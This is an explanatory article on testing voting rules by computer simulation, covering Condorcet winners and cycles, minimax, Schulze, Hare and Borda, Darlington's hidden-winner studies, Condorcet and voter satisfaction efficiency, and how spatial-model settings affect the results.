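# Testing voting rules by simulation: spatial voters, noisy ratings and the hidden Condorcet winner

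## Voting rules, Condorcet winners and what the simulations test

A voting rule is a procedure for turning ballots into a winner. Almost everyone accepts majority rule when there are two candidates, but with three or more there are dozens of rules, and they can elect different people from the same ballots. The argument over which is best goes back at least to the 1770s, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet proposed rival methods. In the late twentieth century, researchers began to study the question by simulation. They generate artificial voters and candidates on a computer, decide which candidate ought to win, and count how often each rule elects that candidate.

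### Head-to-head races and cycles

Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, give an election with eleven voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | B, D, A, C |
| 4 | C, A, B, D |
| 1 | A, C, B, D |
| 1 | A, C, D, B |

We can use rankings like these to run a head-to-head race between two candidates by counting how many voters rank each one above the other. A beats B 6–5, C 7–4 and D 6–5. The margin of a race is the votes for one candidate minus the votes for the other, so A wins by 1, 3 and 1. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning the candidate who wins every head-to-head race.

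But only two voters put A first, and several well-known rules elect someone else. Plurality voting elects B, who has the most first places, with five. Borda's method gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, and also elects B, by 20 points to A's 19. Instant runoff repeatedly drops the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choices. It eliminates D, then A, and C beats B 6–5 in the final round.

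Some elections have no Condorcet winner. In an example from the voting theorist James Green-Armytage, 35 voters rank three candidates A, B, C, another 33 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 32 rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 67–33, B beats C 68–32, and C beats A 65–35, so the majorities form a cycle. Whichever candidate wins, about two-thirds of the voters prefer one particular rival. Voting theorists call an election without a Condorcet winner a Condorcet paradox, and a cycle is the usual cause.

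### The rules

Thirteen rules recur in the simulation studies. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

| Rule | How it finds a winner | Condorcet-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Voters name one candidate each. The most votes wins. | No |
| Approval | Voters approve as many candidates as they like. The most approvals wins. | No |
| Hare (instant runoff, IRV) | Each round drops the candidate with the fewest first places and moves those ballots to the next choice, until one candidate is left. | No |
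| Coombs | Like Hare, but each round drops the candidate with the most last places. | No |
| Borda | On each ballot a candidate earns one point for every rival lower down. The most points wins. | No |
| Black | The Condorcet winner wins. If there is none, the Borda winner does. | Yes |
| Copeland | The candidate with the most head-to-head wins is elected. | Yes |
| Kemeny | Of all possible orderings of the candidates, it finds the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences on the ballots, and elects the name at the top. | Yes |
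| Minimax | The candidate whose largest head-to-head loss is smallest wins. | Yes |
| Schulze | It compares candidates by the strongest chains of head-to-head wins between them. | Yes |
| Range (score) | Voters rate every candidate on a numerical scale. The highest mean wins. | No |
| Majority judgment | Voters grade every candidate on a short verbal scale. The highest median wins. | No |
| STAR | Voters rate candidates from 0 to 5. The two with the highest means go to an automatic runoff, which the candidate with more voters on their side wins. | No |

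Other rules appear less often. Plurality with runoff holds a second vote between the top two candidates. Condorcet-Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Hare winner otherwise. Nanson eliminates every candidate whose Borda score is at or below the average, recalculates the scores, and repeats. Bucklin counts first places, then adds second places, then third, until a candidate has a majority. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head results from the largest margin down, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Dodgson elects the candidate who could become the Condorcet winner with the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on ballots, and Young elects the one who could become the Condorcet winner with the fewest voters removed. SSMD elects the candidate whose losing margins have the smallest sum, and SSSMD squares the margins before adding them.

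Much of the later argument is between minimax and Schulze, and Green-Armytage's cycle shows how each works. A loses one race by 30 votes, B loses one by 34 and C loses one by 36. Minimax elects A, whose loss is the smallest. Schulze rates a chain of wins by its narrowest win. A beats B by 34 and B beats C by 36, so A has a chain to C of strength 34. C's direct win over A has a strength of only 30, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, with a direct win of 34 against a chain of strength 30, so Schulze elects A too. Barring ties, the two rules always agree when there are three candidates, but they can elect different candidates when there are four or more.

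Minimax ties whenever two candidates share the smallest worst loss. A variant called minimax-T2 breaks the tie by comparing their second-worst margins, then their third-worst, and so on.

Minimax can also elect someone who loses every race. The Cornell psychologist Richard Darlington (2016), in *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All*, describes a village of 605 voters that must pick a site for a park. Three candidates for mayor, A, B and C, each back a different site, and they beat one another in a cycle by margins of just over 200. Candidate D says the question needs more study and loses to each of the others by a single vote. Minimax elects D. The Smith set, which is the smallest group of candidates each of whom beats everyone outside the group, consists of A, B and C. (To find it, start with the candidate who has the most wins, add anyone who beat that candidate, then anyone who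 beat one of the additions, and stop when everyone inside beats everyone outside.)

In 2016 Darlington was emphatic that D was the right winner. One voter moving D from last place to first would make D the Condorcet winner, while any other candidate would need more than 100 such changes. He rejected the criterion that a winner must come from the Smith set because it excludes D. But *The case for minimax-TD* (Darlington 2023) recommends a version of minimax that chooses only from the Smith set, under which D loses. He took the idea from the voting theorist Nicolaus Tideman and supported it with a simulation. In nearly 46 million trials, the restricted and unrestricted versions disagreed 1,000 times, and the restricted one chose the candidate closer to the voters on average in 752 of those cases.

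### Why researchers simulate

The properties people want from a voting rule conflict, and the village is one small example. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of turning voters' rankings into a group ranking can meet three mild-looking conditions at once. The conditions are that no single voter dictates the result, that the group ranks one candidate above another whenever every voter does, and that the group's order of any two candidates depends only on how voters order those two. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, summarises a 2012 review by Dan Felsenthal that checked 18 rules against 16 criteria and found that every rule breaks at least six.

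Theorists disagree about whether the Condorcet winner should always be elected. In a 21-voter example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, C wins every head-to-head race but beats B only 11–10. All 21 voters rank B above D, while only 14 rank C above D, and B has 44 Borda points to C's 38. Donald Saari and Michael Dummett would elect B in such cases, while Mathias Risse and Steven Brams would elect C.

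Real elections don't settle the matter either, because no count of the ballots can establish who ought to have won. Voters also vote strategically, candidates shift their positions in response to the contest, and nobody can observe the result another rule would have produced. Several of these obstacles appear in *Electoral Systems Simulator* (2026), a paper on open software for comparing voting systems. The better rules also rarely disagree on real ballots. Flanigan and Volić report that instant runoff and Condorcet methods elect the same person more than 99% of the time in a database of about 3,000 ranked elections from the United States, Scotland and Australia. Those voters were also filling in ballots for instant runoff or its multi-winner version, and might have ranked the candidates differently under another rule.

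Simulation avoids some of these problems. The experimenter can generate as many hard cases as the comparison needs, and knows the right answer in each because they chose it. Simulation also shows how often something happens, whereas a contrived example like the village only proves that it can happen. But every frequency depends on the model that produced the voters.

### Voters as points

Simulations usually use a spatial model, in which voters and candidates are points in a space of opinions with one axis per issue, and each voter prefers nearer candidates to farther ones. Two current software packages, Preferential Voting Tools and VoteKit, have such models built in, according to *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026).

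If there is only one issue, voters and candidates stand on a line and a cycle cannot arise. The median voter's favorite candidate beats all the others, a result called the median voter theorem. Instant runoff can still fail to elect that candidate. In an example from Darlington's 2023 article, twelve voters stand at the points 1 to 12 and candidates A, B and C at 3, 6 and 9. B would beat A 8–4 and C 7–5. But B has only three first-choice votes, against four for A and five for C, so instant runoff eliminates B first and C wins.

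With two issues, cycles become possible. Darlington's 2018 paper shows how with three candidates and three voters. The candidates are A at (1,4), B at (5,5) and C at (6,1). The voters are R at (2,2), S at (3,6) and T at (7,3). The ordinary straight-line distances are:

| | Voter R | Voter S | Voter T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2.24 | 2.83 | 6.08 |
| Candidate B | 4.24 | 2.24 | 2.83 |
| Candidate C | 4.12 | 5.83 | 2.24 |
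| Ranking | A, C, B | B, A, C | C, B, A |

B beats A with the votes of S and T, A beats C with the votes of R and S, and C beats B with the votes of R and T. Each candidate loses one race 2–1, so there is no Condorcet winner, even though every voter prefers the closer candidate in each race.

For rules that need ratings, Darlington subtracts the same distances from 10, so R rates A at 7.76, B at 5.76 and C at 5.88.

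### The hidden winner

R's ratings of B and C differ by only 0.12. If R had ranked B second and C last, B would have beaten both A and C by 2–1, and there would have been no paradox. So if R were really slightly closer to B and misjudged C's position by about an eighth of a unit, that error alone would be enough to turn B from a Condorcet winner into one member of a cycle.

Darlington built his 2016 tests on the argument that a Condorcet paradox is often an accident that hides a "true winner", a candidate who would have won every two-way race if nothing had disturbed the ballots. Voters may be careless or misinformed, the people who turn out may happen to be an unrepresentative sample of the electorate, or some of them may have felt differently a week earlier. He relies on a theorem that Charles Plott published in 1967. If voters are spread symmetrically around a centre in every direction,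 as in a normal distribution, the candidate nearer the centre wins any two-way race. Majorities then follow the order of the candidates' distances from the centre, so they cannot form a cycle. When a cycle does appear among voters drawn from such a population, chance in the sampling must have caused it.

No one could tell from the ballots of R, S and T that B was the hidden winner, because all three margins are 1 and a slip by S in ordering A and B would have hidden A instead. In a larger electorate the margins differ, and their sizes are a clue. If the disturbance was small, the hidden winner probably lost narrowly and would need the fewest changed votes to win every race again. Darlington defends minimax on these grounds, because it picks the candidate who needs the fewest changes, and a simulation can test the argument.

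Some cycles hide no Condorcet winner. In the park village, the three camps sincerely hold opinions that form a cycle, so correcting errors would not remove it. Darlington guesses that such cases are rare but offers no data. Also, someone who sides with Borda has no reason to accept the Condorcet winner as the right answer.

A test of the hidden-winner kind runs in five steps:

1. **Choose a target.** The experimenter decides which candidate will count as the right answer. In a hidden-winner test it is whoever was the Condorcet winner before the disturbance; other tests use measures such as closeness to the average voter.
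2. **Generate an election.** The computer places voters and candidates in the space, works out the ratings and checks that a target exists. Darlington's usual trial in 2016 had 75 voters and 10 candidates on two issues.
3. **Disturb it.** The program adds random error to the ratings, or draws a sample of the voters, or alters a single ballot. Darlington mostly kept only the trials that ended in a paradox, because Condorcet-consistent rules all elect the same person in the rest.
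4. **Apply the rules.** Each rule works on the same disturbed data, with no access to the original.
5. **Score.** A rule that elects the target has a hit, and a rule that elects someone else has a miss. If it names no single winner, it has a tie, which Darlington counts as a failure because a real election has to fill the office. Then the program starts again with new voters and new candidates, in most of his comparisons 100,000 times.

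## Deciding which candidate counts as the true winner

A simulation scores a voting rule by how often it elects the target candidate, or by how close its winner comes to that candidate, so the choice of target partly determines the result. Five targets recur in tests of minimax and competing rules.

| Target | How the program finds it | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner under error-free ratings | Runs every head-to-head race before adding any error | A majority would prefer this candidate to each rival if nobody had misjudged anyone |
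| Condorcet winner of a larger population | Runs the races in the whole population, then lets only a sample vote | Turnout is partly luck, and the people who stayed at home have to live with the result too |
| Most central candidate | Measures each candidate's distance from the average voter | The winner is a compromise among the voters' opinions |
| Highest mean rating | Averages the error-free ratings | Strong preferences count for more than weak ones |
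| Later Condorcet winner | Moves the voters slightly after the election and runs the races again | An officeholder needs majority support during the term as well as on election day |

If anyone other than the Condorcet winner is elected, most voters would have preferred the Condorcet winner. A program can find this candidate using only each voter's order of preference, so it doesn't need to assume that a rating of 7 means the same thing to every voter.

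But a ranking leaves out how strongly people feel. Darlington gives an extreme example in which 99 voters rate two candidates from 0 to 100. Ninety-eight of them rate A one point above B, and the last rates A at 0 and B at 100. A beats B 98–1, but B's total is two points higher. Darlington concedes that B might seem a reasonable winner, but points out that the last voter may be exaggerating. That is a good objection to adding up ratings on real ballots, but a simulation can still define the true winner as the candidate with the highest mean rating, because the program has its voters' true ratings.

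A better objection to that target is that there is no standard unit for comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. *Different uses for voting*, on the website Accurate Democracy, notes this and adds that researchers have turned distance into satisfaction on linear, square-root and logarithmic scales.

The most central candidate is easy to identify only when the electorate has a centre. The voters in the park village don't have one, because they fall into three camps and the preferences of a bird lover and a soccer player can't be averaged. When voters' positions on a scale are skewed, the centre also depends on whether it is defined as the mean or the median. Darlington used the mean in one of his 2016 tests and assumed that this made little difference, which is a safe assumption for the symmetric distribution he used.

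The later-winner target comes from a 1977 remark by H. Peyton Young, who devised the Young rule. He wrote that society runs more smoothly if a majority prefers the officeholder to every other candidate throughout the term. Darlington based an experiment on this remark, and minimax performed best in that one too.

### Condorcet efficiency and voter satisfaction efficiency

Two standard measures turn a target into a percentage. Condorcet efficiency takes the Condorcet winner as the target and skips any election without one:

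$$\text{Condorcet efficiency} = \frac{\text{elections in which the rule elects the Condorcet winner}}{\text{elections that have a Condorcet winner}}$$

Darlington ran 10,000 elections with 501 voters and three candidates on a single left–right line, where there is always a Condorcet winner. Hare elected someone else in 1,506 of them, so its Condorcet efficiency was 84.9%. With 15 candidates, it elected someone else in 7,769, and its efficiency fell to 22.3%. Minimax and Schulze both have an efficiency of 100% by definition, so this measure can't be used to choose between them.

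The other measure takes the highest mean rating as the target and gives partial credit for coming close. It originated with Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, under the name "effectiveness". Later writers call it social utility efficiency or voter satisfaction efficiency (VSE):

$$\text{VSE} = \frac{\text{average rating of the elected candidate} - \text{average rating of a random candidate}}{\text{average rating of the best candidate} - \text{average rating of a random candidate}}$$

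Each average runs over all the simulated elections. A rule that always elects the highest-rated candidate scores 100%, and drawing lots scores 0%.

In Darlington's example, twelve voters are on a line with candidates A at 3, B at 6 and C at 9. B is the Condorcet winner, but Hare eliminates B and elects C. The voters' mean distances from A, B and C are 4, 3 and 3.5, so if ratings are 10 minus the distance, the mean ratings are 6, 7 and 6.5. B has the highest mean rating and is also the candidate closest to the average voter, who is at 6.5.

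In a second election, C stands at 13 instead. C's mean rating drops to 3.5. C has only three first choices, so Hare eliminates C and elects B.

| | A | B | C | Random candidate | Hare winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C at 9 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 | C, 6.5 |
| C at 13 | 6 | 7 | 3.5 | 5.5 | B, 7 |
| Average | | 7 | | 6 | 6.75 |

Hare's VSE over the two elections is (6.75 − 6) / (7 − 6), or 75%, and its Condorcet efficiency is 50%. The first election lowered its VSE less than its Condorcet efficiency because C was a tolerable second best.

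Accurate Democracy objects that subtracting the random candidate's score exaggerates the differences between rules. Without the subtraction, Hare would score 6.75 / 7, or 96%. But that 96% depends on the arbitrary 10 in "10 minus the distance". If ratings were 100 minus the distance, it would become 99.7%, while VSE would still be 75%. So the subtraction seems methodologically right to me, though a gap of ten points in VSE can be a small difference in voters' actual satisfaction.

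Weber did not place voters in a space. In his "random society" each voter's utility for each candidate is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The GitHub user endolith, in *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*, has transcribed the main results. With two candidates every rule amounts to a majority vote, and its effectiveness is √(2/3), or 81.65%. It falls short of 100% because a vote records which candidate a voter prefers and not by how much. In a large electorate the figure equals the correlation between a voter's vote, counted as +1 or −1, and the gap between that voter's two utilities. The average size of the gap is 1/3 and its standard deviation is 1/√6, which gives 0.8165. The same correlation implies that the majority's choice has the lower total utility in about one contest in five. (Some later versions of the measure first stretch each voter's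 utilities to run from 0 to 1. Every voter's gap is then the same size, and a majority vote scores 100%.)

As the number of candidates grows, plurality drops to 75% with three and 50% with ten, while Borda rises to 87% and 95%. Borda improves because a voter's ranking of many candidates shows roughly how much the voter likes each one.

### When the targets agree

Even in a two-way race, the majority's choice and the highest-rated candidate often differ in a random society, but they need not differ at all in a spatial model with many voters.

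Suppose a very large electorate is densest at the centre and thins out equally in every direction, as in a normal distribution where opinions vary equally on each issue. Candidate P is nearer the centre than candidate Q. The points equally far from P and Q form a line. Voters on P's side of that line prefer P, and the centre is on P's side.

We can pair each voter on Q's side with a voter at the mirror-image point across the line. The mirror voter's distances to P and Q are the original voter's distances swapped, so if the original voter rates Q at 8 and P at 5, the mirror voter rates P at 8 and Q at 5. Together they give each candidate one vote and 13 rating points, so the pair cancels out.

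But the mirror point is always closer to the centre, where the cloud is denser, so P's side has voters left over after the pairing. All of them prefer P and rate P higher. P therefore wins the race and has the higher mean rating. The same holds for any two candidates, so the most central candidate is the Condorcet winner and has the highest mean rating. It doesn't matter how ratings fall with distance, as long as they do fall.

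Plott's 1967 theorem requires only that voters balance around the centre on every axis, so the cloud can be an oval. Any line through the centre then has half the voters on each side. The line dividing P's voters from Q's lies on Q's side of the centre, so P still gets more than half. But the theorem is about majorities, and in an oval cloud the mean ratings can favour Q instead. Suppose there are three voters in a row, at (−4,0), (0,0) and (4,0), with P at (0,3) and Q at (4,0). Ratings are again 10 minus the distance.

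| | Voter at (−4,0) | Voter at (0,0) | Voter at (4,0) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5.67 |
| Q | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

P is closer to the centre and beats Q 2–1, but Q has the higher mean rating. If ratings fell with the square of the distance, P would have the higher mean. The highest-rated candidate would then always be the one nearest the mean voter, because a candidate's average squared distance from the voters equals its squared distance from the mean voter plus a constant that is the same for every candidate. The formula for ratings can therefore change which candidate counts as the true winner.

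When the Hare winner and the Condorcet winner differ, the Condorcet winner is usually the more central candidate. Darlington simulated 60 combinations of voters, candidates and issues. When the two winners differed, the Hare winner was less central in 92% of cases on average, ranging from 81% to 98% across the combinations.

### When the ranking changes with the target

Three of Darlington's eleven studies in 2016 used the most central candidate as the target, with his usual 75 voters and two issues. Study 4 compared minimax-T2 with Schulze and Copeland, and Study 8 compared it with Kemeny, both using only elections without a Condorcet winner. Study 5 compared it with four rules that are not Condorcet-consistent, on all elections. From Darlington's raw counts, the rules found the most central candidate this often:

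| Study | Rival rule | Candidates | Minimax-T2 | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Schulze | 10 | 53.3% | 49.1% |
| 4 | Copeland | 10 | 53.3% | 2.1% |
| 8 | Kemeny | 4 | 73.9% | 33.8% |
| 5 | Coombs | 10 | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| 5 | Hare | 10 | 85.6% | 47.6% |
| 5 | Plurality | 10 | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Approval | 10 | 85.6% | 10.0% |

Minimax-T2 led everywhere, though ties, which Darlington counts as failures, explain much of the gap for Copeland and Kemeny.

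The approval figure looks wrong. Picking one of ten candidates at random would also succeed 10% of the time, and approval scored 10% in Darlington's tests with rating error and with sampling too. His voters each approved between one and five candidates. If those were their favourites, the approval winner should have been central far more often than a random pick. I suspect a programming error. In his 2018 paper, which used a different way of deciding whom voters approve, approval beat Hare and plurality.

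In Study 5, minimax missed the most central candidate in 14% of trials. Darlington found that only about one such election in 38 lacks a Condorcet winner, so minimax was electing the Condorcet winner in nearly all of the trials. With 75 voters, the Condorcet winner and the most central candidate therefore differ in roughly one election in seven. They can differ because the mirror-image argument assumes a smooth cloud of voters, and 75 voters are scattered unevenly.

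In the 2018 paper, Darlington used centrality as the target again, with 13 rules and 100 voters, and range voting came first. It picked a more central candidate than minimax in 6,835 trials and a less central one in 2,433. Range voting elects the candidate with the highest mean rating, and the voters knew their exact distance from every candidate, so their ratings held almost the same information as the target. Darlington gives the result little practical weight for that reason and because range voting is easy to manipulate.

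In Study 11 (2016), Darlington added an "excellence" term, a score for traits such as honesty and experience that raises a candidate's rating with every voter, and changed the target to the candidate with the highest mean rating. Borda beat minimax-T2 in a comparison that also included Kemeny, plurality, approval, Hare and Coombs. Unlike minimax, Borda takes into account how many candidates a voter ranks between two rivals, which roughly measures how much better the voter thinks one is than the other.

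Darlington gives no figures for Study 11. He sets aside Borda's win there because Borda is not Condorcet-consistent and is easy to manipulate, and because it fell behind minimax again when he removed the excellence term. So the new target was apparently not enough to put Borda ahead without the new voters. He also argues that candidates who reach the ballot have already been selected for excellence and differ little on it. If he is wrong about that, Study 11 is the most realistic of the eleven. The paper's abstract claims that minimax "always soundly beat all other tested systems", but Study 11 contradicts this.

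A target may favour the rules built for it. Sometimes it does so by definition, since Condorcet-consistent rules always have a Condorcet efficiency of 100%, and range voting with exact ratings always has a VSE of 100%. A hidden-winner test is less circular, because the disturbed ballots no longer reveal the winner. But a test with small disturbances still suits minimax, which elects the candidate who needs the smallest change to the ballots to become the Condorcet winner.

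Darlington replies that people may disagree about which of his targets matters most, but minimax led on all of them, leaving Study 11 aside. The other rules also kept nearly the same order, with only Schulze and Coombs ever swapping places. Schulze had 90% as many successes as minimax-T2 with rating error, 93% with sampling and 92% on centrality. Hare had 69%, 49% and 56%, and plurality had 48%, 46% and 34%.

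The agreement across Studies 1 to 10 is weaker support than it seems because their targets are so similar. Of the five kinds of target, four are the Condorcet winner of an electorate before something disturbed it. The fifth is the most central candidate, who is also the Condorcet winner in about six out of seven elections of the size Darlington generated. The agreement shows that the result holds under several kinds of disturbance, but someone who thinks the Condorcet winner is the wrong target has no reason to be persuaded by it.

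Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, tested seven rules for both Condorcet efficiency and social utility efficiency, in random societies and in spatial models. Borda, Black and Coombs did well on both measures, plurality did badly, and approval, Hare and plurality with runoff mostly came in between. Strategic voting can change how the rules rank. Hayes (1987), in *Efficiency Comparisons of Voting Systems with Strategic Voting*, simulated small electorates whose members knew a good deal about one another's preferences. Earlier work with sincere voters had ranked Borda first, approval second and plurality last, but when voters were strategic, plurality came first, Borda second and approval last on one of her two measures.

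Surveys of real voters also provide some evidence. *The Relative Efficiency of Approval and Condorcet Voting Procedures* (1991) uses "feeling thermometer" scores from American presidential election surveys between 1972 and 1984, in which respondents rated how warmly they felt towards each politician. The candidates a Condorcet method would have elected had almost the same average score as those approval voting would have elected, while plurality's winners scored significantly lower. For those candidates, at least, choosing by majorities instead of approvals would have reduced voters' satisfaction very little.

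## Generating voters, candidates and error-free ratings

Before a program can hide a winner, it has to build an election that has one. With a spatial model that takes four steps:

1. Draw a position for each voter and each candidate. Darlington usually draws two independent numbers for each, one per issue, from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Measure the straight-line distance from every voter to every candidate. With 75 voters and 10 candidates there are 750 distances.
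3. Turn each distance into a rating, normally by subtracting it from 10.
4. Turn each voter's ratings into the ballots that the rules need, such as rankings, approvals or scores.

If voter *i* has position *v* and candidate *j* has position *c* on each of *D* issues, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$r_{ij} = 10 - \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{D}(v_{ik}-c_{jk})^2}$$

With Darlington's two issues, the average distance between a voter and a candidate is √π, or about 1.77. So a typical rating is a little above 8, and about two ratings in a thousand fall below 5.

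Darlington draws new voters for every trial. A program could instead keep one electorate and change only the candidates, which would suit a question about a particular town. But 75 voters drawn once will lean one way or another by chance, and that lean would affect every trial.

The number of trials matters less than the other choices, as long as it isn't small. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 trials and 0.16 after 100,000. The free Python library elsim follows nearly the same four steps. According to its guide, *Election Simulator 3000*, it runs about 25,000 elections a second on a laptop processor. It accepts a fixed random seed, so others can regenerate the same elections.

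### How many issues, and how closely they are related

Majority preferences on a single issue have no cycles, so all the Condorcet-consistent rules elect the same candidate, barring ties. A one-issue test can therefore distinguish minimax from Hare but not from Schulze. *On the performance of voting systems in spatial voting simulations* (2012) tests twelve rules on a single issue, with up to 15 candidates and several distributions of voters and candidates. The Condorcet-consistent rules did better than the traditional ones under every distribution.

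Hare elects the Condorcet winner more often when there are more issues. With one issue, two neighbours are enough to surround a candidate and take most of the first-place votes that candidate would otherwise get, but with two or more issues it takes more neighbours. In *Disagreement of Counting Methods in Simulated Ranked Preference Elections*, Calia and Sivek (2023) simulated elections with six candidates and 10,000 voters. Hare agreed with the Condorcet winner 84% of the time with two issues and 91% with three.

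Issues may also be correlated, as when a voter's view on taxes predicts their view on public spending. The cloud of voters is then an oval instead of a circle. If every pair of issues has correlation *C*, the variance along the oval's longest axis is 1 + (*D* − 1)*C*, and along every other axis it is 1 − *C*. elsim can therefore save time by drawing uncorrelated numbers and stretching one axis. With two issues and a correlation of 0.5, the variances are 1.5 and 0.5, and the cloud is about 1.7 times as long as it is wide. A perfect correlation would put everyone on a line, so correlated issues behave like fewer issues.

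### How far apart the candidates are

The choice that affects the results most is the ratio of the candidates' standard deviation to the voters'. At 1.0, candidates are as spread out as voters, while at 0.5 they are bunched around the middle.

Chamberlin and Cohen (1978), in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, simulated elections with four candidates and four issues, using spreads of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.5. They also tried impartial culture, a model with no space in it, in which each voter picks a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely. Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reproduces their Condorcet efficiencies, in per cent:

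| Voters | Rule | Impartial culture | Spread 0.4 | Spread 1.0 | Spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Coombs | 93 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| 21 | Borda | 86 | 83 | 83 | 92 |
| 21 | Hare | 92 | 72 | 75 | 90 |
| 21 | Plurality | 69 | 59 | 53 | 77 |
| 1,000 | Coombs | 91 | 81 | 99 | 99 |
| 1,000 | Borda | 89 | 85 | 86 | 97 |
| 1,000 | Hare | 92 | 32 | 60 | 84 |
| 1,000 | Plurality | 69 | 27 | 33 | 70 |

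With 1,000 voters, Hare finds the Condorcet winner 32%, 60% or 84% of the time depending on this one setting.

An example with a single issue shows why. Suppose many voters are normally distributed around 0 on a line, with a standard deviation of 1, and three candidates are at −0.4, 0 and 0.4. The middle candidate would beat either rival head to head, but is the first choice only of voters between −0.2 and 0.2, who are 16% of the electorate. The other two get 42% each, so Hare eliminates the middle candidate first. If the outer candidates are instead at −1.5 and 1.5, the middle candidate is the first choice of everyone between −0.75 and 0.75, or 55% of voters, and wins outright. The middle candidate starts to win under Hare once the outer candidates are more than about 0.86 from the centre.

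Plurality did even worse when the candidates were bunched together. With the low spread and 1,000 voters, it elected the candidate nearest the centre of the electorate in 23% of elections and the farthest of the four in 38%. Both figures are worse than the 25% expected from a random draw. The Condorcet winner was the nearest candidate in 87% of elections, and the Hare winner was the nearest in 33%.

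Merrill varied more settings. The next table shows Condorcet efficiencies from his 1988 book, with five candidates and 1,000 voters. "Random society" is another name for impartial culture.

| Spread | Issues | Correlation | Plurality | Hare | Approval | Borda | Coombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random society | – | – | 60 | 88 | 67 | 85 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 21 | 34 | 73 | 84 | 90 |
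| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 27 | 38 | 75 | 86 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 28 | 50 | 76 | 87 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 42 | 72 | 82 | 88 or 94 | 94 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 57 | 78 | 74 | 86 | 97 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 61 | 83 | 81 | 89 | 95 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0.5 | 67 | 86 | 78 | 89 | 97 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 81 | 97 | 84 | 92 | 97 |

Accurate Democracy has two copies of this table online, and they are easy to misread when compared because their columns are in different orders. One starts with a spread of 1.0, and the other, in *Compare One-Winner Voting Systems*, starts with 0.5. The figures under each label agree except for one Borda figure, which is 88 in the first copy and 94 in the second.

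In Merrill's figures, the pattern of opinion changes the relative standing of the rules as well as their efficiencies, although Accurate Democracy comments that it affects only the efficiencies. Hare beats Borda by 97 to 92 with four unrelated issues and spread-out candidates, but loses by 34 to 84 with two correlated issues and bunched candidates. Approval barely changes, so it is behind Hare in most of the lower rows and far ahead in the upper ones. Plurality's VSE ranges from 93% in its most favourable setting to −1% in its least favourable, where its winners are slightly worse on average than a random candidate.

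It's hard to say which spread is realistic. Candidates would bunch together if they all chased the large group of voters in the middle, but Merrill concluded from his simulations that candidates who want to win do not end up at the median under plurality, plurality with runoff or Hare. If so, the spread depends partly on the rule, and a comparison that gives every rule the same bunched candidates probably makes Hare look worse than it should. Darlington draws candidates from the same distribution as voters, so his spread is always 1.0.

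### How often there is no Condorcet winner

The numbers of voters and candidates matter mainly through the frequency of Condorcet paradoxes, since two Condorcet-consistent rules can differ only in those elections.

| Source | Model | Voters | Candidates | Elections without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darlington | Normal, two issues | 75 | 4 | 1 in 183 (0.5%) |
| Darlington | Normal, two issues | 75 | 10 | 1 in 38 (2.6%) |
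| Darlington | Normal | 10,000 | 10 | Almost none |
| Calia and Sivek | Spatial, two issues | 100 | 4 | 2.4% |
| Calia and Sivek | Spatial, two issues | 100 | 6 | 5.1% |
| Calia and Sivek | Spatial, two issues | 10,000 | 6 | 0.9% |
| Darlington | Random ratings | 75 | 5 | 2,595 in 10,000 (26%) |
| Darlington | Random ratings | 75 | 40 | 8,082 in 10,000 (81%) |

Darlington found a paradox rate of 1 in 38 with ten candidates, from ten million trials, and 1 in 183 with four candidates, from about nine million. At those rates, a program has to generate about 3.8 million ten-candidate elections or 18 million four-candidate elections to collect 100,000 paradoxes.

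In a normal cloud, paradoxes disappear as the electorate grows because the margins grow faster than the luck of the draw. The line dividing the supporters of two candidates lies at a distance *h* from the centre of the electorate, where

$$h = \frac{d_Q^2 - d_P^2}{2\,|PQ|}$$

Here *d* is each candidate's distance from the centre and |*PQ*| is the distance between the two. If the voters' positions on each issue are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the nearer candidate's expected share of the vote is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below *h*. If P is at (0.5, 0) and Q is at (0, 1), *h* is 0.34 and P can expect 63% of the vote. With 75 voters, P's expected margin is about 20 votes. Because the voters are drawn at random, the margin has a standard deviation of about 8, so Q will sometimes win. With 10,000 voters, the expected margin is about 2,600 and the standard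 deviation is under 100, so Q has no realistic chance.

Placing the candidates closer together shrinks *h* in proportion. With a spread of 0.4, P's expected share drops to 55%. The smaller share makes upsets more common and probably explains why Merrill found a Condorcet winner in 98% or 99% of spatial elections with a spread of 0.5 and in at least 99% with a spread of 1.0.

Calia and Sivek's paradox rate for four candidates is more than four times Darlington's, although they used more voters. One likely reason is that their number of voters, 100, is even. If the top two candidates tie 50–50 head to head, neither is a Condorcet winner, even though there is no cycle. This effect can be large in tiny electorates. In *Finding the Fairest Voting System Using Likelihood Analysis*, Pandit and Cutrone (2023) generated random rankings of three candidates and counted how often the majority preferences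 failed to form a consistent order, with ties included. The rate was 31% with four voters, 7% with five and 24% with ten. An odd number of voters with complete rankings, such as Darlington's usual 75, avoids the problem.

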